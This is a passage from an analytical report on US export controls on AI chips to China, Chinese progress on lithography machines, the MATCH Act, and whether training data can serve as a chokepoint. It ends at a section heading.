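In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 it told foreign factories to treat advanced processors as controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise. That month it also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule but took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

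The US government loosened its policy on direct sales, but the change mattered less than expected. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has about the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

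The Chinese government was one reason for the low number. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that China withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and says that the government has urged companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it holds some American export licences.

### The rule of November 2026

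Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import H100s could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

On 16 November 2026 the department announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if the seller knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo,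 or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips.

BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already served these customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a website shows its users.

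Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or in several that work as a unit. At 16,000 per chip, that is about 750 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, they could perform

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is far too little for a frontier model, but it comes close to what DeepSeek used to train V3.

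The rule also requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. This applies to all customers except companies with American headquarters, which are exempt if the exporter files reports. The government can add other countries and may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

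Another provision will make it harder for chip designers based in restricted countries, or owned by companies there, to have advanced processors made abroad. BIS has also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting certain model weights. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

Chinese companies still have ways to use advanced chips. A company could rent a little under the threshold at each of several unconnected data centres, or claim that its chips run a recommender system, which would be hard to check from outside. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

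### Early effects

The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so nobody has measured its effect on Chinese models. The most reliable evidence is companies' public statements. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access to computing could slow development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Executives might blame Washington to excuse slow growth, or play down the harm to avoid alarming investors.

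Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which has not yet happened (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The same report links a delay at Z.AI partly to better protection against distillation.

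Suppliers and lenders have reacted faster than the developers. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that ByteDance would have used, and that at least two server makers suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

Prices are the closest thing to a measure of the restrictions' effect. The cost of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while prices of controlled chips inside China have risen, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). A control that keeps Chinese customers out of foreign data centres would push prices in these directions, but rents change for many reasons and the rise in China may have begun earlier.

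Analysts mostly expect the gap between American and Chinese models to grow in 2027. InternetUA's *Обмеження США на чипи Nvidia збільшать відставання Китаю у сфері ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast of a wider gap, even though the performance gap had narrowed to 3 percent in September. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, says the lag could reach nine months. Even the state-run Global Times, in Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), quotes the industry expert Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap at the frontier "could persist for quite some time".

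### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed investigation

Renting chips can be hard to tell from smuggling them, as Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the American government's request, Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

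Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier that month after reports about his ties to a Megaspeed executive, and returned the same day.

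In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of the servers. They would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues give a much higher figure, at least $11 billion in 2026 alone, and estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Their category includes ordinary servers, which China may legally buy, but the goods passing through Malaysia and Indonesia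 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many were AI servers.

Researchers disagree about the trend in smuggling. One who spoke to Bloomberg, quoted by EconoTimes, thought it had peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, though smugglers may have become better at hiding it. Nanos and colleagues instead see average prices rising sharply in 2026. There is strong evidence that smuggling has been large, but not yet enough to determine whether enforcement has reduced it.

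### The three leaks compared

Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 percent of the AI computing available to Chinese companies, according to an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this supply would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The new rule has made that growth unlikely.

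| Source of compute | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| H200s sold to China under licence, to November 2026 | 40,000 |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | about 750,000 |
| Chips rented abroad, end of 2026 (projected before the rule) | about 1 million |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, total so far | about 1.2 million |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | about 19 million |

The smuggling figure is the least certain. It comes from dividing the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts by 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the rate in Amazon's 2023 cluster. Newer chips do more work for the same power, which would raise the total, while the power used for cooling and networking would lower it.

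EconoTimes cites a rough estimate that the compute inside China is a third Chinese-made, a third legally imported and a third smuggled. If 30 percent of Chinese companies' total compute is abroad, smuggled chips make up about 23 percent of the total, and the two sources together make up about 53 percent. This is reasonably close to Grunewald's own estimate of almost half. Cutting off both sources would therefore leave Chinese companies with about half the compute they have now, assuming that nothing replaced what they lost.

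### How fast Chinese production can grow

According to Somala and Bye, Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because each chip is much weaker, their total computing power will be about 4 percent of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total computing power. Feith, a former American official, similarly says Nvidia's best chips are now five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

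SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, runs at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. According to Tao, SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10 percent in the year to September, to the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month. Most of that capacity makes older kinds of chip, so advanced production could grow faster if SMIC converted factories or reduced defects. But Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and China's has to grow faster than that of the United States to close the gap.

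Memory may also limit Huawei's output. The 1.5 million figure is for finished chips, so it already reflects any shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If SMIC doubled its output of processors, Huawei could sell twice as many AI chips only if CXMT and other memory makers kept up.

China's largest sites show the same weakness. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

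A four-year lag in chips can mean a much shorter lag in models. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year and training compute fourfold, the 25-fold gap between Huawei and Nvidia amounts to a delay of about ten months.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares two possible policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the controls on renting and smuggling strictly and stops licensing the H200. The table gives the ratio of American to Chinese compute in each case, with the delay it implies at the same growth rates:

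| American policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Delay in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Delay in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American companies | Grows slowly | 7-fold | 6 months | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Rentals through American companies | Grows quickly | 7-fold | 6 months | 3-fold | 4 months |
| Strict enforcement | Grows slowly | 12-fold | 8 months | 17-fold | 9 months |
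| Strict enforcement | Grows quickly | 12-fold | 8 months | 5-fold | 5 months |

Strict enforcement of chip restrictions adds about two months to the US lead over China in 2027. By 2030 it adds about four months if Chinese production grows slowly, but less than two if it grows quickly. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy that falls short of strict enforcement, because the White House keeps changing its mind and fears retaliation from China, which dominates the processing of rare earths and could restrict their sale.

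These estimated delays also depend on both countries using similar shares of their compute for frontier training. The Chinese government could shorten the delays by directing most of the country's chips to one developer, but that would leave fewer for everyone else.

### Whether the controls build up Chinese suppliers

Opponents of the controls argue that they shift customers from Nvidia to Huawei. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the restrictions may do more for Chinese chipmakers than subsidies did. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concedes that the controls have bought time, but says they have also created a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence.

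Nvidia has a lot to lose in China, where it still had 55 percent of the AI chip market in 2025 despite the export controls. Alibaba now says it will train its next model on Chinese chips. Each large customer that switches gives Chinese engineers more practice and more reason to improve the software, and the resulting technology would remain even if American policy changed.

But the argument assumes that China would keep buying American chips if the US allowed it, and China's treatment of the H200 suggests it would not. The Chinese government held up 600,000 of these chips in Hong Kong when Chinese companies were desperate for compute. Together, the chips had about four-fifths as much computing power as Huawei's whole production for 2026. The government's willingness to forgo that much suggests it is already protecting Chinese suppliers.

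Extra demand also can't raise SMIC's output much, because its factories are nearly full and it already has more orders than it can meet. For the next few years, its output depends mainly on machines, defect rates and memory supply. Higher revenue will help pay for improvements in these, so the controls probably do speed up China's chip industry in the long run. But they also reduce the compute Chinese developers have now, and that effect is much better documented. Selling H200s would give those developers a large amount of compute immediately, in exchange for an uncertain slowdown in Huawei's progress years later.

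Restricting access to advanced chips costs American companies money either way. That cost has to be weighed against a lead of a few months. The value of that lead depends on what each country does with its best models during that time.

### Estimates for the two aims

Chip restrictions will probably help the United States hold a lead until about 2032. This estimate treats the help as over once the compute gap falls below 2.5-fold, which gives a lead of less than three months. If the gap in Rhodium Group's scenarios kept changing at the same yearly rate after 2030, fast Chinese chip production would bring it that low around 2031 with rentals allowed and in 2032 with strict enforcement. With slow production, the gap would stay above 2.5-fold until at least 2036. Some of the gap would exist without controls, since American companies spend far more on chips.

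Restricting chips is much less effective at denying a fixed capability. If a dangerous ability first appears in an American model in December 2026, China's leading developers could probably match it between June and August 2027. If efficiency keeps rising tenfold a year, a Chinese company that never used more than 750 H100s could reproduce a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP by about the middle of 2028. Small groups in most other countries can rent or buy 750 H100s without a licence, so money is a greater obstacle for them than export law.

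Several observations over the next year would change these dates:

- If BIS licenses most existing Chinese tenants by 17 February 2027, or Washington gives up the rule in a deal with Beijing, the gap in 2027 will be closer to sixfold than twelvefold.
- If controlled chips keep getting more expensive inside China while the mismatch in trade records shrinks, enforcement is probably working.
- If Huawei's output rises well above 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, the advantage for holding a lead could end before 2031. A shortage of Chinese high-bandwidth memory would push the date back.
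- If Alibaba trains a model near the frontier entirely on Chinese chips, the chip gap matters less than these figures imply.
- If Moonshot loses its overseas computing and still releases a major model within six months, developers can adapt better than its own staff reportedly expect.

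## How long China will depend on foreign lithography machines

China's chipmakers print their advanced chips on imported machines, almost all from ASML. Chinese companies have begun to build immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind before EUV, but chipmakers probably won't use them to make AI chips in large numbers until the early 2030s. Chinese EUV machines will probably take until the late 2030s. China could make more AI chips with domestic DUV machines and better ones with EUV machines.

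### How a lithography machine prints a chip

A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of a chip from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer and add new material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is

width = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25.

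Advanced DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). Immersion models put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35, so their limit is 36 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, which lowers the limit to 10 nm.

Names of chip generations such as "7 nm" no longer match any measurement on the chip. The finest lines on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide, which is still too narrow for a single immersion exposure. Chipmakers therefore use multipatterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018, and SMIC uses the same method today.

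Multipatterning takes a lot of machine time. ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, so it can process only 110 an hour when a layer needs three exposures. Each pass also has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres and can introduce defects. If every extra pass ruined 1 percent of the chips, 30 extra passes would ruin 26 percent. SMIC has tried to reach the 5 nm generation with DUV, but apparently still loses too many chips to defects, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

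EUV can print many of these layers in one pass, but the machines are much harder to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. A laser produces the light by turning droplets of tin into plasma. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the masks and the vacuum system each took around ten years to develop. ASML sells immersion DUV machines for close to $90 million and EUV machines for more than $200 million.

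Electron beams can draw even finer lines, and Hangzhou's city government has announced a machine that uses one. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that the machine can't replace EUV because the beam draws the pattern point by point, which is fast enough for prototypes but far too slow for mass production.

### ASML and its suppliers

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and in 2024 it had 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines. Nikon had the rest. ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Some of the suppliers are nearly as hard to replace as ASML. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the EUV optics through a subsidiary that works only for ASML, and ASML owns 24.9 percent of that subsidiary. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, which makes its light sources. ASML's contracts forbid core suppliers to sell EUV parts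 to anyone else.

Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The Dutch government has since restricted many of the better models, but some Chinese chipmakers can still buy the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine from 2015 that can make 7 nm chips.

### A forecast based on ASML's history

In the AI Futures Project forecast of June 2026, Low, Turner and Dean start by assuming that China will need about as long as ASML and its customers did to get lithography machines into commercial production. They count this as achieved when chipmakers use Chinese machines for large-scale commercial production, at 7 nm for immersion DUV and 5 nm for EUV, rather than when a machine first prints a few working chips in a laboratory.

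One way to estimate how long China will depend on foreign lithography machines is the industry method, which takes the time the world's chip industry needed to go from early development to commercial production and adds it to the year China started. Another is the product method, which matches a recent Chinese prototype to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to commercial production.

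| Milestone | Method | Years it took before | Starting point in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV | Industry | 30 (1988 to 2018) | 2002, founding of the toolmaker SMEE | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV | Industry | 27 (1991 to 2018) | 2011, SMEE's first DUV machine | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product | 8 (2007 to 2015) | 2025 prototype | 2033 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product | 11 (2007 to 2018) | 2025 prototype | 2036 |
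| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2021, start of serious work | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 12 (2008 to 2020) | 2025 prototype | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 14 (2006 to 2020) | 2025 prototype | 2039 |

The DUV dates cluster around 2035, and the forecast treats the late 2030s as the anchor for EUV.

The industry method probably overestimates how long China will need to develop DUV machines. Between 1988 and 2018 chipmakers went through many generations and made money from each, and for most of those years nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips. The 2036 date is probably also too late, though by less. It includes the three years between ASML's first 7 nm-capable machine and TSMC's first commercial 7 nm chips, but SMIC has already learned to make such chips on imported machines and would probably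 need less than three years to adapt its process to a Chinese one. So 2033 looks like the most useful of the four DUV dates.

China also has some advantages that ASML lacked. ASML tried liquid xenon in its EUV light source before it switched to tin, and Chinese engineers can skip xenon and other dead ends. They can get ASML's knowledge through hacking and hiring. People in China's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Chinese engineers can also take apart imported DUV machines, and intermediaries buy second-hand ASML parts for them. Money is less of a problem. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they invested, while the third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to spend, and lithography is one of its targets.

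Other differences favour ASML. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf led their fields before work on EUV began, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings for the main kinds of DUV machine, so even a fully Chinese machine might depend on Japanese chemicals. ASML also developed its EUV machines with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which invested in the company and tested the machines on real wafers. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them. SMEE built a prototype DUV machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold hardly any since.

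The three forecasters don't quantify these adjustments. For DUV, the advantages seem to outweigh the disadvantages, because the technology is old and China has plenty of machines to study. For EUV, the two seem more evenly balanced.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026, a month after the forecast came out, The Information reported that China had started producing immersion DUV machines. It expected about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML supplies in a typical year. Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that took over engineering teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. The first customers were SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Aishengna had delivered all five machines by 30 July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*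 (2026).

These deliveries don't yet refute the forecast, because the chipmakers are still checking whether the machines are good enough for production. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), doubts that these checks will be quick, because a commercial machine has to run around the clock for a year. The machines reportedly print 28 nm chips in single exposures and can reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but nobody has published their speed, accuracy or yield. Many critical parts come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays in getting them.

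Low, Turner and Dean forecast that China would have a machine comparable to ASML's 2009 NXT:1950i by 2027. If the machines Aishengna has delivered are that good, China got there about a year early. At ASML's pace, it would then have a machine well suited to 7 nm production in 2032 and large-scale 7 nm production in 2035.

Aishengna would also have to build far more machines. If it made 20 in 2027 and doubled its output every year, it would make 160 in 2030. Its total would not pass the roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024 until that year. That growth would be difficult for a company still waiting for Japanese parts. It can count on customers, though, because China now requires new chip production lines to get at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

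### Why other forecasts give earlier dates

Some other forecasts are much more optimistic about China. In September 2026 the bank UBS predicted high-volume manufacturing of immersion DUV machines in two to five years and no viable EUV machine within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. In March, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave a date of 2030. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has several questions about Chinese lithography, including one by DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* The Metaculus figures below are from November 2025.

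| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Turner and Dean | 2032 to 2038 | 2037 to 2044 | Large-scale commercial production of 7 nm and 5 nm chips |
| UBS | 2028 to 2031 | After 2036 | High-volume manufacturing for DUV, a viable machine for EUV |
| Dylan Patel | By 2030 | By 2030 | Fully Chinese DUV machines, "pre-commercial" EUV machines |
| Metaculus | 80% before 2028 | 90% before 2033 | Any volume production with a Chinese immersion machine; volume production with EUV at a Chinese factory |

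Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 even if China needed another decade to make chips with EUV. The Metaculus DUV question doesn't require 7 nm chips, so a single production line making 28 nm chips might be enough. The median Metaculus forecast for China to manufacture EUV equipment was June 2027, but one working prototype might satisfy that question. At most 38 people answered each of these questions. AI Futures Project finds the forecasts run by RAND, an American research organisation, similarly sensitive to wording.

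UBS's DUV forecast is harder to reconcile with ASML's history. UBS analysts studied patents for light sources and lasers, and concluded that China is about where ASML was in 2004. ASML took another 11 years to build a machine well suited to 7 nm production, and at that pace China would have one in 2037. UBS forecasts 2028 to 2031, so it must either expect China to move two to five times as fast as ASML did or be thinking of machines for less advanced chips. The second explanation seems more likely, given what Aishengna is delivering.

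ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. This fits the slower forecasts, but he was describing a general lag and gave no date for any particular machine. Chinese chip executives and academics have proposed that the five-year plan ending in 2030 aim for stable production at 14 nm and only a trial line at 7 nm on domestic equipment. They may have kept the target modest to win more funding, but they know the industry better than most outside forecasters.

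### China's EUV prototype and light sources

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and includes parts from old ASML machines. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) confirms that it generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government wants it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

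The light source is one of the main obstacles. A team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines deliver around 600. A wafer needs a certain amount of light, so each exposure would take about six times as long with the Harbin source. Another team uses a solid-state laser and converts 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent.

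In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed another EUV light source. It said that 90 percent of the components were Chinese and that the device would be ready for sale in three to five years. According to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), the device's reported performance is far below what chipmakers need. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that export restrictions are pointless. Ahn had said in April that China might demonstrate an EUV system once but was unlikely to build one for mass production within a decade.

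ASML's machines will have improved by then. High NA EUV raises the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55 and lowers the resolution limit of a single exposure from 10 nm to 6 nm. ASML and TSMC plan to use it with larger masks, which TSMC (2026) expects to be ready for production by 2033.

### The MATCH Act and the servicing of installed machines

Almost all of China's advanced chips are made with ASML machines that are already in its factories. A ban on new sales would stop China from adding more, but a ban on servicing could reduce the number that work, because lithography machines need constant calibration and new parts. ASML keeps staff at its customers' factories to provide both. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are still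 allowed to.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026) would close this gap. As introduced in April 2026, it would give allies 150 days to ban sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. Allies would also have to stop servicing machines at China's advanced factories, including through remote help, software updates and training. If they refused, the United States would impose the bans itself, on the grounds that the machines contain American technology.

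The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is softer. It gives allies 240 days, and it requires a licence for servicing but does not require officials to refuse one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. According to American Compass, senators have put a stronger version into their draft of the annual defence act.

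Some experts told ChinaTalk that without servicing, all the affected machines would stop working within a year, but ChinaTalk doubts this. Most of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese and could join the chipmakers. Beijing RSLaser might replace some of the lasers, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts. Chinese factories have also been preparing for a ban. The bill could still have a large effect if only some of the machines stopped. If a fifth of the 180 imported DUV machines failed in the first year, China would lose 36, almost twice as many as Aishengna plans to build in 2027.

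A servicing ban could also help Chinese toolmakers in the long run. Their biggest handicap has been that chipmakers prefer ASML's machines, and a chipmaker that can't keep those running has a strong reason to test and improve domestic ones. But the ban would first reduce China's current output, and lithography machines are the equipment Chinese suppliers are least able to replace.

The Dutch government strongly opposes the Match Act. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and JP Morgan cut its forecast of the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because of the bill, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). Congress was due to vote in December, but Senator Ruben Gallego said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026).

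Both House texts would expire five years after becoming law. If one became law in early 2027, it would expire in early 2032, around when China may no longer need ASML's DUV machines.

### What better algorithms change

Better algorithms make older chips more useful, though they don't make lithography machines easier to build. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold each year, developers a year from now can reach it with a tenth as many 7 nm chips, and printing them will take a tenth as much time on a DUV machine. Huawei's Ascend 950 has roughly a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's best chip, so at that rate it could do in ten months what Nvidia's chip does now.

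As algorithms become more efficient, China needs fewer lithography machines to reach any given level of AI capability. This doesn't close the gap with American developers, who get the same gains.

AI could also speed up the work on lithography. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can help write, and better simulations could replace some experiments. Engineers would still have to test mirrors, light sources and coatings physically, and chipmakers would still have to run wafers for months to find out what fails. The AI Futures Project considers this speedup one of the largest uncertainties in its forecast.

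### Estimates for the two aims

China will probably depend on foreign immersion machines for large-scale 7 nm production until about 2032, with a plausible range of 2029 to 2036. This estimate is about three years earlier than the middle of Low, Turner and Dean's range, because SMIC already knows how to make 7 nm chips and Aishengna has a guaranteed market. For EUV machines, the best estimate is about 2038, with a range of 2034 to 2044.

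Lithography controls will probably help the United States hold a lead until about 2034. The 2032 estimate for chip export rules assumed fast growth in Chinese chip production, which before 2032 would require imported DUV machines and foreign servicing. If Congress and U.S. allies cut these off, slow growth becomes more likely, and the lead could last until 2036 or later. Otherwise, the controls may stop helping much around 2032.

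Lithography controls do almost nothing to stop small groups from reaching a fixed level of AI capability, because these groups buy or rent finished chips. The controls also work too slowly to stop China's leading developers, who could probably catch up within months.

Speed and yield figures from an Aishengna machine in commercial use would narrow the DUV estimate most. Good results by the end of 2027, along with close to 20 deliveries, would move the estimate to about 2030, while fewer than ten deliveries would move it towards 2035. If Aishengna still needs Japanese parts by then, Japan could stop production however well the machines work. A first wafer from the Shenzhen EUV prototype before 2028 would bring the EUV estimate forward by a year or two at most, since ASML shipped its first demonstration machines 14 years before TSMC made 5 nm chips with EUV.

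## Whether high-quality data can be controlled

Training data is generally a weak chokepoint because it is easy to copy. The main exception is dangerous biological data that laboratories haven't published yet, which a government could still keep from small actors for some years. The table applies the five tests of a chokepoint to four kinds of data, with hazardous data split by whether it is already public.

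| Kind of data | Few suppliers | Suppliers can withhold it | Outsiders can detect its use | Hard to replace | Need persists as methods improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Licensed or private collections | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Partly |
| Expert-made training material | Partly | Until they sell it | Rarely | No | So far |
| Hazardous data, already public | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
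| Hazardous data, unpublished | Yes | Yes | In secured facilities | Yes | Partly |

### Public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast when language models would use up the public supply of text. Its 2024 version estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. Only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can train on that part several times. Adjusted for quality and repetition, the effective stock was about 400 trillion tokens.

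The largest training sets then had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the stock after

ln(400 / 10) / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years

This agrees with the forecast's median date of 2028. The range ran from 2026 to 2032.

Developers have since turned increasingly to synthetic data, which models generate. The supply is large, with OpenAI's models reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. In open-ended subjects nobody can check quality automatically, and *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that generated text is less varied than human writing. Models that train repeatedly on their own output also drift away from how people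 write, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed a shortage of data among the things that could slow AI progress by 2030.

Even if public text runs out, nobody gains control over it, because every developer can train on the same web pages. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds about 130 trillion tokens, and no government could recall every copy of it.

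Small developers would also feel a shortage last. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C FLOP needs

tokens = √(20 × C / 6)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 1.8 trillion, little more than 1 percent of Common Crawl. A data shortage would therefore hold back the leading developers first, and is more likely to narrow their lead than protect it.

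### Licensed and private collections

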